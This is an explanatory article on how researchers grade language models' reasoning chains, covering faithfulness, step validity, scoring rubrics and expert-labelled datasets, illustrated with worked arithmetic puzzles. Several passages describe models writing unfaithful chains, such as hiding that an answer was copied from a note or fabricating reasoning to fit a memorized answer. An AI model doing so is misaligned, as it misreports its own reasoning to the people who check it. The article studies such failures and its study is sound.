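# Judging the reasoning chains of language models: correctness, relevance and adherence to constraints

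## What a reasoning chain is and why the answer alone does not grade it

A reasoning chain is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Researchers also call it a "trace" or a "chain of thought". Developers read chains to find where a solution went wrong, and some use them to train the next model, so they need a way to tell a good chain from a bad one. Human experts can grade the steps one by one. Trained scoring models and other language models can do this faster, and in formal subjects a proof checker can do it mechanically.

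*Thinking*, a page of developer documentation from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The working uses Euclid's algorithm, which divides the larger number by the smaller, then keeps dividing the last divisor by the last remainder until the remainder is zero.

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
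- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The last nonzero remainder is 21, which is the answer. Each line is a step, and the lines together are the chain. The response is the short explanation and the number 21 that the model then writes for the user.

Where one step ends and the next begins is partly a matter of convention. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), notes that simple rules split the text at each sentence or blank line. But models pick up different formatting habits from their training data, so the same rule can produce steps of different sizes for different models. Some researchers ask a language model to split the text instead.

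### From prompted steps to rewarded answers

Lee and Hockenmaier credit step-by-step reasoning to two papers from 2022. Wei and colleagues put a few worked solutions into the prompt, and the model imitated their form. Kojima and colleagues simply told the model to think step by step. Both methods raised scores on problems that take several operations, such as school arithmetic.

Developers later trained this habit into the models, mostly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training procedure raises the probability of the attempts that earn a reward. A model that has learned in this way to write a long chain before its response is called a reasoning model.

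The simplest reward compares the final answer with an answer key. It needs no human reader, so developers can apply it to very large numbers of problems, but it treats the chain as a single block. Suppose a model botches the subtraction in the first line above and gets a remainder of 105, where the true remainder is 147. If it carries on correctly from there, it writes:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 105
- 462 = 4 × 105 + 42
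- 105 = 2 × 42 + 21
- 42 = 2 × 21 + 0

The answer is again 21, because 105 happens to have the same greatest common divisor with 462 as 147 does. The chain gets the full reward, and training makes the bad subtraction more likely along with the three good divisions. On most other problems the same slip would lead to a wrong answer and no reward, so answer-based training does discourage bad arithmetic on average. It does little to discourage faults that seldom change the answer, such as applying a theorem without checking its conditions or failing to examine a case that turns out not to matter.

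Developers can also reward the steps separately with a process reward model, which is trained to give each step a numerical score. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) describes this feedback as denser than a reward for the outcome alone.

### How answer and chain come apart

The chain with 105 in it reaches the right answer despite a faulty step because its errors cancel. As other causes of this result, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) also lists memorization and spurious correlation, where the model has picked up on a feature of the question that merely tends to occur with the right answer. Lee and Hockenmaier describe "shortcut reasoning", in which a model guesses the answer directly from the question and writes an invalid chain on the way to it. When human annotators compared chains with reference solutions for *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026),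 they gave low marks to the steps in 66 of the 996 chains with correct answers.

The opposite case is a wrong answer after mostly sound steps. A model could carry out all three of the original divisions correctly and then report 7, the last quotient, instead of 21, the last remainder above zero. A teacher would give this most of the marks, but grading it against an answer key gives it none, the same score as a page of nonsense. The difference matters to anyone trying to repair the model, because the first failure calls for a fix to the last line and the second for a fix to everything.

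### Validity and faithfulness

A step is valid if it follows from the question and the earlier steps without error, and a chain is valid if all its steps are. A chain is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A chain can have one of these properties without the other. Suppose the question about 1071 and 462 comes with a note giving the answer as 21. A model could take 21 from the note, write out the three correct divisions, and never mention the note. The chain would be valid but unfaithful, because the answer came from the note. A chain with the wrong remainder of 105 would be invalid, but it would still be faithful if the model relied on that remainder to reach its answer.

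The term "faithfulness" can mislead because papers use it in different senses. Lee and Hockenmaier found that it most often means logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is close to validity. Only some papers use it for the match between a chain and the model's internal process.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, propose testing faithfulness in this second sense by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. If someone changed 147 to 148 in the first line, a model that depended on its chain should finish at 2. A model that had copied 21 from the margin would still write 21, but so would a model that noticed the altered number and corrected it. An unchanged answer is therefore inconclusive until someone reads what the model wrote after the edit.

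Earlier experiments give some reason to doubt that a model's stated reasoning determines its answer. Nwadike and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lanham and colleagues, in which answers sometimes stayed the same when the stated reasoning was paraphrased, truncated or even injected with errors. They also cite a 2025 reply by Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that many faithfulness tests are too strict because they require a chain to state every cue that influenced the answer. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness and try to improve it, rather than discard chains as evidence because they are sometimes unfaithful.

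### Access to raw chains

Grading a chain requires reading it, and outsiders mostly cannot read the chains of the best-known commercial models. OpenAI hid the raw chain when it launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison reported that one of the company's stated reasons was competitive advantage, which he took to mean stopping rivals from training on the chains. He objected that hiding how a model had evaluated a prompt "feels like a big step backwards". In *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, from May 2025, OpenAI gives safety as the reason for showing reasoning only in summary.

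The practice is now common among developers of closed models, that is, models whose weights (the numbers a network learns in training) the developer keeps to itself. As of autumn 2026:

- OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning of its hosted models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, though developers can request a summary.
- Anthropic has no setting that returns the raw chain. For Claude Fable 5.2 the default is to return no reasoning text at all; on request, users get a summary, which a different model writes.
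- Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers Gemini 4 Argon, describes a default of returning only the final output, with optional summaries and an encrypted record of the model's internal reasoning.
- xAI's *Model Capabilities* describes encrypted reasoning content for Grok 4.7. Users can send it back to the model to continue a conversation.

The three lines of Euclid's algorithm in Anthropic's example are a summary of this kind. Summarizing does no harm in an illustration, but it is a problem in a study because a grader cannot tell whether the model skipped a missing step or the summarizer dropped it. The summarizer may also remove the model's mistakes.

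Many studies therefore use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One such family is OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains to companies that host these models how to pass the raw chain on to users. The essay *what is reasoning* (2026) shows that the output is one continuous stream of text, in which one marker opens the analysis and another opens the final answer. Researchers can read all of the analysis, but it is an open question how far their findings apply to closed models.

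### Answer accuracy as evidence

Most benchmarks still score only the final answer, for good reasons. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* calls this kind of scoring simple, objective and comparable across models. It is also easy to automate, since a short program can compare an answer with a key, and it leaves little room for dispute. Grading steps means deciding where the steps are, what counts as a fault, and whom to believe when two graders disagree. Answer keys do contain mistakes, and Nwadike and colleagues point to audits in which correcting them changed the ranking of models, but a wrong key is easy to fix once someone has found it.

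Nwadike and colleagues accept that answers measure performance on a task, but deny that answers are good evidence of reasoning. Their argument starts by defining reasoning as a search through a sequence of states. Each step depends on the state before it, and the search stops when some condition is met, so the route and the number of steps vary with the input. Euclid's algorithm fits this definition. Each division depends on the last remainder, the procedure stops when the remainder is zero, and some pairs of numbers take many more divisions than others.

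A model can also answer correctly without any such search. It can reproduce text it has seen before, which the paper calls memorization. For example, one benchmark question asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something, and the model needs to have stored the term "appeal to ignorance" to answer it. A model can also rely on a learned association, which the paper calls comprehension. Asked where Sammy might go to be where the people are, it can pick "populated areas" because it associates "populated" with "people".

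Exposure during training can turn a test of reasoning into a test of a weaker ability. A model that has seen three school arithmetic problems may have to reason through the fourth, whereas a model that has seen ten thousand may be completing a familiar pattern, and both get the same mark for a correct answer.

The paper adds an argument from computational complexity for examining the chain. A language model produces each token (a word or piece of a word) in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Theoretical results cited in the paper indicate that one pass cannot in general carry out a computation that needs more sequential steps as the input gets longer. Writing intermediate steps gets around this limit because each new pass can build on what the model has already written. If a model does search, then, the written chain is a natural place for it to do so. In principle, researchers could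 look for the search in the model's internal activations instead, but these are hard to interpret, and developers of closed models rarely share them.

How much the answer alone can tell us depends on what the score is for. The case against relying on it rests largely on defining reasoning as a certain kind of process, since a score that ignores the process can then be only indirect evidence of reasoning. Someone who only wants to know whether a model will solve new problems can reply that testing it on fresh problems guards well enough against memorization, and that a procedure that is right only by luck will soon be wrong. The GSM-Symbolic benchmark takes this approach, replacing a fixed set of arithmetic questions with many controlled variants. The reply is strongest for problems that a program can generate in large numbers. It is weaker for hard problems, because *Complex Problem Solving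 in Large Language Models* notes that truly new ones are difficult to produce. It also does not help a student who learns from the steps, or an automated agent that acts on one of them before the final answer arrives.

Nwadike and colleagues propose that researchers state how strong their evidence is. Level 0 reports answers only. Level 1 also publishes the chains but does not test them, and Level 2 checks the steps and reports the result in two figures:

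- The **step validity rate** is the share of steps in a chain that pass the check, averaged over all chains.
- The **verified solution rate** is the share of chains in which every step passes.

The sound three-step chain for 1071 and 462 and the four-step chain with the bad subtraction both reach the right answer, so their answer accuracy is 100%. Their step validity rate is the average of 1 and 3/4, or 87.5%, and their verified solution rate is 50%. A model can raise its step validity rate by padding the chain with trivial truths. The verified solution rate penalizes long chains. If every step independently had a 99% chance of passing, only about 37% of hundred-step chains would pass at every step.

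The paper recommends two further measurements where feasible. One is the share of deliberate edits to a chain that change the answer as expected, which bears on faithfulness. The other is accuracy averaged over several limits on chain length, which gives credit to models that reach the right answer early. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* treats answers, chains and step scores as complementary kinds of evidence for different claims, rather than as a ladder. It points out that even good step scores do not show whether a model would reason differently if the evidence changed.

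Both Level 2 figures also depend on the criteria for passing a step. A program that checks arithmetic would accept the line 462 = 4 × 105 + 42 because it is true, even though 105 should not appear in the solution.

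## The criteria and how they differ

Before working out what share of a model's steps pass, a grader has to settle what a step must do to pass. Lee and Hockenmaier reviewed the criteria that researchers use and sorted them into four groups:

- A step is grounded if its facts agree with the question and with any documents that come with it.
- A step is valid in the sense already given: it follows without error from what came before.
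- A step is coherent if the chain has already stated what the step relies on.
- A step is useful if it brings the chain closer to the correct answer. (The survey's word is "utility".)

*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) uses the same four groups. Three other criteria are common in scoring instructions. A step is relevant if it concerns the question asked. A chain is complete if it contains everything a reader needs to get from the question to the answer. A chain adheres to the problem's constraints if its solution meets the problem's conditions, and so does every intermediate state to which those conditions apply.

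### A sound chain and seven faults

Pens cost 3 pounds and notebooks cost 5. Ana spends exactly 31 pounds and buys more pens than notebooks. How many of each does she buy? With p for the number of pens and n for the number of notebooks, a sound chain is:

1. The pens cost 3p pounds and the notebooks 5n pounds, so 3p + 5n = 31.
2. Seven notebooks would cost 35 pounds, so n is at most 6.
3. For n = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the money left for pens is 31, 26, 21, 16, 11, 6 and 1 pounds.
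4. Only 21 and 6 are multiples of 3, so Ana bought either 7 pens and 2 notebooks or 2 pens and 5 notebooks.
5. She bought more pens than notebooks, so she bought 7 pens and 2 notebooks.

Each row of this table makes one change to the chain and leaves the other steps alone.

| Criterion that fails | Change | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Step 5 begins "She bought at least three more pens than notebooks" | The question has no "at least three" |
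| Validity | In step 3, 16 becomes 17 | 31 − 15 is 16 |
| Coherence | Step 3 disappears | Step 4 uses 21 and 6, which have not come up before |
| Relevance | A new step notes that the name Ana reads the same backwards | This has nothing to do with the purchase |
| Usefulness | A new step after step 1 rewrites the equation as 5n + 3p = 31 | This is true but gets no closer to the answer |
| Completeness | Step 5 disappears, and the response still gives 7 pens and 2 notebooks | Nothing rules out 2 pens and 5 notebooks |
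| Constraint adherence | Step 5 becomes "Both options cost 31 pounds, so she bought 2 pens and 5 notebooks" | She bought more pens than notebooks |

The answer is still right in the first six rows, so an answer key would catch only the last fault.

The step in the first row is ungrounded but valid, because it misquotes the question and then reasons correctly from the misquotation. If Ana had bought at least three more pens than notebooks, 7 and 2 would be the only option left. Lee and Hockenmaier illustrate the same distinction with the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965. The statement is ungrounded if the question gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76, which add up to 1955.

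Many papers treat coherence as a part of validity, since both depend on the earlier steps. The survey separates them because a step can be valid but incoherent. In the chain without step 3, step 4 is still true, and a reader could work out 21 and 6 from the equation, so the step is valid. It is incoherent because the chain omits that working. Researchers who want incoherent chains for a test can shuffle the steps of a good one.

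In these examples, two of the criteria fail only alongside another. The remark about Ana's name is irrelevant and therefore also useless. A useless step can still be relevant. Rewriting the equation, for example, is on topic but achieves nothing. The last row breaks the constraint, and it is also invalid because its conclusion contradicts the question. Constraints are still worth checking separately, because 2 pens and 5 notebooks do cost 31 pounds, and a program that checks only the arithmetic would accept them.

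A grader also has to know when a constraint applies. Step 4 of the sound chain mentions 2 pens and 5 notebooks without breaking any rule, because the condition applies to what Ana buys and step 4 only lists candidates. In a river-crossing puzzle, by contrast, the limit on the boat applies to every trip.

### Different readings of validity and usefulness

Lee and Hockenmaier found three definitions of validity. In work on factual and commonsense questions, a step usually counts as valid if the earlier steps entail it, meaning that it must be true if they are. Some authors require only that the step not contradict the earlier ones. In mathematics, validity often means correct calculation.

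Suppose a chain goes straight from step 2 to "so n is 2". The first two steps also allow n to be 5, so a grader checking for entailment would fail this step. A grader checking for contradictions would pass it, and one checking arithmetic would find none to check. Because n is in fact 2, the chain could still reach the right answer without another error.

The usefulness of a reasoning step can mean progress along a known solution. The survey's example is the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. Adding 5 and 7 to make 12 is useful if that operation belongs to a correct solution. Usefulness can also mean the chance of reaching the correct answer from that point. Researchers can estimate this chance using only the correct answer, without human labels or worked solutions.

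Graders using the two readings can disagree about a good step. A chain might include the step that n must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which cuts the seven cases in step 3 to two. A grader who compares the chain with the five steps above would find no match and might give no credit, while a grader who estimates the chance of success should raise that estimate.

Validity and usefulness can even point in opposite directions. In the next chain, steps 1, 2 and 5 are as before, but steps 3 and 4 both contain an error:

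- Step 3: For n = 0 to 6, the money left for pens is 31, 26, 24, 16, 11, 6 and 1 pounds.
- Step 4: Only 24 and 6 are multiples of 3. Dividing them by 3 gives 7 and 2, so Ana bought either 7 pens and 2 notebooks or 2 pens and 5 notebooks.

Buying two notebooks leaves 21 pounds, not 24, and 24 divided by 3 is 8, not 7. The errors cancel, so the chain reaches the right answer. If the model had divided correctly, it would have ended with 8 pens and 2 notebooks, which cost 34 pounds. The division step is therefore invalid but useful on the second reading.

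The step validity rate of this chain is 60%, since three of its five steps pass. The human graders in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* scored chains from 0 to 10, with up to 7 points for the share of standard steps that a chain covers correctly and 3 points for a correct answer. If the five steps of the sound chain are the standard ones, the chain with canceling errors earns 7 × 3/5 + 3 = 7.2 points before penalties, even though both of its key calculations are wrong.

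### One word, several criteria

Papers do not use these terms consistently. Faithfulness, for example, has at least two meanings beyond the two described earlier. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), it covers internal consistency, following logical rules and staying on topic, so a tangent or a hidden assumption lowers the score. *ReFact* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which deals with questions about long documents, calls a chain faithful if it keeps to the documents, even where they contradict what the model learned in training. If a model had learned that notebooks usually cost 2 pounds and used that price for Ana's, its chain would be unfaithful in this sense, even if it showed exactly how the model got its answer.

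According to Lee and Hockenmaier, the most common definition of hallucination covers both nonsense and departures from the source. It therefore combines failures of validity, coherence and groundedness. Some authors restrict it to statements that the source does not support. Jin and colleagues widen it to include true facts from the documents that are not needed for the answer. Their judge, a language model with written scoring instructions, lowers the hallucination score for such facts. If the question about Ana had included the price of erasers, a chain that repeated the price would lose marks for hallucination.

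Informativeness usually means adding new information that helps to derive the answer, which makes it close to usefulness. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), which deals with models that recommend items based on a user's past behavior, uses the term more narrowly. An informative chain in that report gives specific guidance for the recommendation without revealing the item the model is supposed to predict.

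Even the definition of coherence varies between papers. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) defines it as following logically from the preceding steps, which amounts to validity, and defines relevance as being grounded in the problem and addressing it. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) also uses "step coherence" for steps that follow logically from the previous one. The chain without step 3 is incoherent in the survey's sense but could pass under either of these definitions of coherence. Two papers that both report a coherence score may therefore have measured different things.

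Lee and Hockenmaier also changed the terms of their survey. The first criterion was "groundedness" in the preprint but is "factuality" in the version published in November 2025. In the preprint, they had pointed out that factuality is usually defined as agreement with reliable outside sources, which leaves out agreement with the question itself, such as copying the numbers in a mathematics problem correctly.

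Criteria with different definitions can still produce strongly correlated scores. The judge in *Brittlebench* (2026) rated chains for multiple-choice questions on several dimensions from 0 to 100. All the dimensions correlated at 0.9 or above, so the researchers kept only the overall score. The correlations alone don't show whether chains that are good in one respect tend to be good in the others, or whether the judge based all its scores on a single impression.

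Other results suggest that the distinctions are real. Lee and Hockenmaier found that automatic evaluators that were good at detecting invalid steps also tended to be good at detecting incoherent ones, but skill at judging validity did little to predict skill at judging groundedness. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, chains with incorrect steps were more likely to reach the right answer if they stayed relevant and coherent. A grader who recorded only whether every step was correct would not have distinguished between those chains.

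### How much a chain may leave unsaid

Explicit constraints, calculations and copied facts are the easiest things to grade consistently, because anyone can check that 7 is more than 2, that 31 − 15 is 16, or that the notebooks cost 5 pounds in the question. Entailment is harder to judge in everyday language than in algebra, because ordinary words carry unstated assumptions.

Usefulness defined as a probability is less objective than it looks, because the probability depends on which model finishes the chain. A strong model can recover from almost any early step, so hardly any step matters much when such a model finishes the chain. Under the other reading, the result depends on which solution the grader chose as the standard.

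Coherence and completeness depend most on the reader, because both concern how much a chain may leave out. Lee and Hockenmaier call judgments of coherence inherently subjective. In a collection of science explanations they cite, one group of annotators marked the statement "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step, and another group marked it as unnecessary. The survey found no consensus on which steps a chain may omit. It recommends that researchers collect a large set of human judgments about omissions to compare coherence scores against.

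The sound chain about Ana also has gaps. Step 4 leaves out the calculation that 21 divided by 3 is 7, which a child might need, though an adult would hardly notice its absence. More importantly, the chain also omits the condition that Ana buys only whole pens and whole notebooks, without which the equation has infinitely many solutions.

The criteria can conflict over whether a chain should state an assumption that the problem leaves out. Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, instruct their judge to fail chains that invent constraints, such as assuming that x is an integer when the problem does not say so. A judge who applied that rule literally could fail a chain for stating that Ana buys whole pens, while a judge who was strict about coherence could fail a chain that left this out. Sensible graders would accept both versions, but only because they know that shops sell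 pens whole.

### What four rubrics from 2026 penalize

A rubric is a fixed set of scoring instructions, usually given to a language model judge in these studies. Four rubrics from 2026 address different concerns about reasoning chains, which explains much of what they penalize.

Jin and colleagues want models to pick out the few facts that matter in a long document, so their ideal chain is "minimal and sufficient". Their judge scores five dimensions from 1 to 5. A single minor fact that is true but unnecessary normally limits two scores to 4, and several such facts limit them to 3. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) presents PUMA, a method that stops a model once its steps start to repeat earlier ones. The paper's rubric rewards one clear line of reasoning and gives no credit for extra branches or repeated checks.

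Lin and colleagues worry instead about models that have memorized an answer and then make up reasoning to fit it. They describe a model that chose the right option in a medical question but named the wrong bacterium. It said this bacterium had the toxin mechanism of the one that causes whooping cough, then invented a laboratory use to match. Their rubric has separate pass marks for the answer, background knowledge, calculation, logic and assertions, and a chain is good only if it passes all of them. The chain fails on assertions if a number appears without explanation, and on calculation if the number comes from a visible arithmetic error.

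The fourth rubric comes from *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of legal reasoning in Chinese. It covers the order of the steps, completeness, correctness and repetition. Reasonable restatement does not count as repetition, because lawyers often need to recall a fact when they apply a statute to it.

| Feature of the chain | Long documents (ReFact) | Early stopping (PUMA) | Fabricated reasoning | Legal reasoning |
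|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Lowers the score for structure | Lowers conciseness | No rule | Defect, unless it is a reasonable restatement |
| True but irrelevant fact | Lowers factuality and hallucination scores | No credit | Passes on knowledge | No specific rule |
| Abandoned attempt | Lowers the score for structure | No credit; lowers coherence if left unresolved | Fails if it leaves a contradiction | Defect if it leaves a contradiction |
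| Invented assumption | Lowers factuality and hallucination scores | No specific rule | Fails on assertions | Defect in correctness |

Because of these differences, a chain can do well under one rubric and fail under another. Suppose a model writes only: "Try 7 pens and 2 notebooks. They cost 21 + 10 = 31 pounds, and 7 is more than 2." The chain is short, repeats nothing and confirms that the answer meets both conditions, so it should do well under a rubric that rewards economy. It should fail under the rubric for fabricated reasoning, because it doesn't show how the model arrived at 7 and 2. The chain is a good check of the answer, but it provides very little evidence that the model can find such answers without having seen them before.

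Rubrics also differ in whether they count the same fault more than once. Cai and colleagues tell their judge to report each fault once, under the criterion that fits best. Jin and colleagues have their judge score every dimension independently, so one irrelevant fact can lower two or three scores. Averaging those scores then gives irrelevance more weight than a reader might guess from the dimensions' names.

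Shortening a chain can improve it on one criterion and worsen it on another. Min and colleagues had a judge rate full chains and chains that PUMA had cut short, on a scale from 10 to 100. Full chains scored slightly higher for completeness, 67.6 against 64.8, and far lower for conciseness, 15.7 against 40.2. To test the judge, a human annotator compared 100 pairs of chains without knowing where they came from, and preferred the same chain as the judge in 85% of them. That is decent agreement on which chain is better overall, but it does not test the four scores separately. Nwadike and colleagues regard rubrics as a fallback when no mechanical check is available, and advise researchers to treat the results as weaker evidence.

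### Exploration that the model later corrects

Reasoning models often try an idea, notice a problem and abandon it. A chain about Ana might read: "Five notebooks cost 25 pounds, which leaves 6 pounds for 2 pens. So the answer is 2 pens and 5 notebooks. Wait, she bought more pens than notebooks. Two notebooks leave 21 pounds, which buys 7 pens." Trying five notebooks is not an error, since the sound chain also examines that case. The dispute is over whether the second sentence counts as an error, since it is false when the model writes it but the model then retracts it.

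One answer is that it should count as an error, because each step is graded on its own and this one is wrong whatever comes after it. A person who stopped reading there would be misled, and a software agent might already have placed the order. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) is strict about detours in general, with a rubric that penalizes irrelevant tangents even if they eventually lead to the correct answer.

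Unnecessary steps can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Jin and colleagues describe a model that had to name the body of water near a footballer's birthplace. It found that he was born in Deptford, London, and that Deptford lies on the Thames, which was the expected answer. It then went on to consider other waterways in the documents and changed its answer to Deptford Creek.

The other answer is that a corrected error should not count, because the final argument does not depend on it, just as a published proof is not marked down for failed attempts in the author's notebook. Lee and Hockenmaier observe that existing measures were not designed for chains with hesitation and backtracking. Under these measures, a wrong step scores low on validity and usefulness even if the model corrects it immediately. Training a model on such scores might discourage it from acknowledging mistakes, which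 would be worse than an untidy chain.

Some rubrics take a middle position. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) compares pairs of chains that both reach the right answer. Its judge penalizes digressions but accepts an alternative derivation or an extra check if the chain explicitly reconciles it with the surrounding reasoning. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* applies its first-error penalty to the first critical error that affects the main line of reasoning, so an error on an abandoned branch would not lower the score.

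The experiments by Min and colleagues suggest that the timing of exploration matters. In five reasoning models, between 41% and 52% of the tokens in a chain came after the model had reached its final answer. Much of that text repeats or rechecks earlier work. With full chains, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open-weight model from 2025, averaged 58.0% accuracy on five mathematics and science benchmarks. Stopping as soon as consecutive trial answers agreed cut the tokens by 82% but lowered accuracy to 35.1%. PUMA, which stops once the steps become repetitive and a further check shows that the answer is stable, cut the tokens by 36% and scored 60.2%.

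A rubric that penalized all exploration would therefore have penalized some of the work that produced this model's correct answers. A grader can avoid this by recording a withdrawn claim as a wrong step but leaving it out when judging whether the final argument is valid. In the chain about Ana, the grader would record one error and still judge the solution sound.

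## How experts label steps, and how often correct answers contain faulty ones

An answer key cannot reveal a faulty step behind a correct answer, so researchers have paid people to read solutions and mark the errors. Much of the evidence comes from three collections of these human labels. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) presents REVEAL, which covers general-knowledge questions. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers mathematics from grade school to olympiad level, and *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended.

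| | REVEAL | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,002 chains, 3,360 steps | 3,400 solutions | 200 solutions, 1,860 steps |
| Models | Flan-PaLM-540B, GPT-3, Flan-UL2-20B | Twelve Qwen and Llama models | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Label | Relevance, type, factual support and logic of each step | Position of the first error | Right or wrong for each step |
| People per solution | Five for each of two tasks | Three to five | One, then three rounds of review |

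The models in REVEAL and ProcessBench write their reasoning and answer as one text, so the labels apply to the reasoning chain. The models in Hard2Verify reason first and then write a proof in the response. Experts graded only the proof, so mistakes a model fixed before writing it do not count.

### Cutting the text into steps

Jacovi and colleagues used a standard program to split each chain into sentences. This method suits short chains in which every sentence makes one claim, and their chains averaged 3.4 steps.

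Zheng and colleagues found that splitting solutions at blank lines cut some into fragments and left others in long paragraphs with several inferences. So they removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones. The model changed the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and they dropped any solution whose final answer changed.

Pandit and colleagues instead told the models to tag each step as they wrote, and then removed responses that packed a proof into a few long, dense steps.

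The output of reasoning models is harder to divide into steps because one sentence can contain two. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits the sentence "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" because the first half calculates and the second half plans a check. Split this finely, chains from the reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged about 456 steps on problems from AIME 2024, an American high school competition. Solutions in ProcessBench averaged between five and nine steps.

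The size of the steps affects the share that pass. If the five-step chain about Ana's pens and notebooks had 17 in place of 16 in the third step, a grader who failed only that step would pass four steps out of five, or 80%. If each of the seven amounts in the third step were its own step, and the grader failed only the one with the wrong number, ten out of eleven would pass, or 91%. The chain contains an error either way, so the share of fully valid chains is easier to compare across studies than the share of valid steps.

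### Instructions to annotators

Labeling instructions differ in what they count as an error. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an influential paper on training process reward models, used three labels. A neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress toward the solution, and every other step is negative. The labels therefore combine validity with usefulness.

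The experts who labeled ProcessBench had doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and had to pass an examination first. The instructions list four kinds of error:

- wrong calculations or misapplied formulas
- invalid deductions and unwarranted assumptions
- misunderstood concepts
- missing conditions or justifications that affect the validity of the solution

Annotators could also use their own judgment and did not have to name the kind of error. They still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Annotators for Hard2Verify also had official solutions, but were told that other approaches could also be valid.

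The Hard2Verify instructions are stricter about gaps in a proof. If the model uses a theorem, the annotator must check that the theorem's assumptions hold and that the model has stated the theorem's conclusion correctly. If the model claims that a second case follows by a similar argument, the annotator must confirm that it does. If the model leaves out a case, there is no faulty sentence to mark, so the annotator marks the last step as incorrect.

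Experts can also disagree about whether a true but unsupported statement is an error. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026), which trains an automatic scorer for proofs, marks the first unjustified step. If a proof makes a true but unsupported claim in step 4 and a real mistake in step 7, the first error can be step 4 under LeanPRM's rule and step 7 under ProcessBench's. The LeanPRM researchers suspect that this difference explains most of the gap between their scorer and the ProcessBench labels, but have not tested this directly.

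For REVEAL, annotators first decided whether a step was relevant and whether it introduced a fact, drew an inference or did both. They compared each fact with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs, which could fully or partly support it, contradict it, or do neither. They judged inferences against the question and the earlier steps. The researchers separated the two tasks because reading evidence closely and judging logic can interfere with each other.

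Annotators judged the logic separately from the facts by assuming that all stated facts were true. In one example, a chain gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference counts as valid. Another chain contains two true facts, that a black widow is a spider and that peaches are a fruit, but the conclusion that a black widow would have a use for peaches does not follow from them.

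### Steps after the first error

Researchers need a rule for labeling the steps that come after an error. In the chain about Ana with 17 in the third step, the fourth step still picks the right multiples of 3 from the list, because neither 16 nor 17 is a multiple of 3, and the fifth step chooses correctly between the two options. Three common rules label this chain differently.

| Rule | Steps 1 and 2 | Step 3 | Steps 4 and 5 | Share of steps right |
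|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | Right | Wrong | No label | Not available |
| Judge later steps on their own premises | Right | Wrong | Right | 80% |
| Fail every step that depends on an error | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 40% |

ProcessBench labels each solution only up to its first error. Zheng and colleagues argue that labels after that point become debatable. If a model finds that x is 2 when it should be 3, its later algebra can follow every rule and still rest on a wrong value. Stopping early also saves expert time. At first, when every step the model proposed was bad, the labelers for *Let's Verify Step by Step* wrote their own step and continued. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress, so the researchers changed the procedure to stop at the first bad step. In REVEAL, an inference that follows a failed inference gets no verdict,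 but annotators still check the facts.

Judging later steps on their own premises shows how many separate mistakes a model made. Under a similar rule in *BioPRM* (2026), which deals with laboratory protocols, an early error does not automatically make unchanged later steps wrong. For example, a wrong temperature in one step need not make a later instruction to label the tubes wrong.

Hard2Verify counts a step as incorrect if it depends on an earlier error. Its instructions give the example of a solution with the step 1 + 1 = 3, followed by 3 + 5 = 8. The second step is correct arithmetic, but both are marked incorrect. Pandit and colleagues took this rule from mathematics competitions, where a solution must be correct throughout to earn full marks.

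None of the three rules specifies how to treat an error that the model later corrects, and reasoning models check their work often. Lee and colleagues counted about 19 checks of a recent step and about six checks of a finished answer per chain. Most of the wrong steps in these models' chains played no part in deriving the final answer. A language model judged which steps were wrong, so this finding is weaker than one from expert labels. It still suggests that a first-error label is a poor indicator of whether a self-correcting chain ends in a sound argument.

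### Disagreement and discarded cases

Annotators often disagree about individual steps. Jacovi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. It was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic. They excluded a chain from the main collection if fewer than three of the five annotators chose the same label for even one step. They published these chains, 18% of the total, separately as hard cases. Disputes about logic most often involved calculations or units. Many disputes about facts involved background knowledge or the boundary between two labels.

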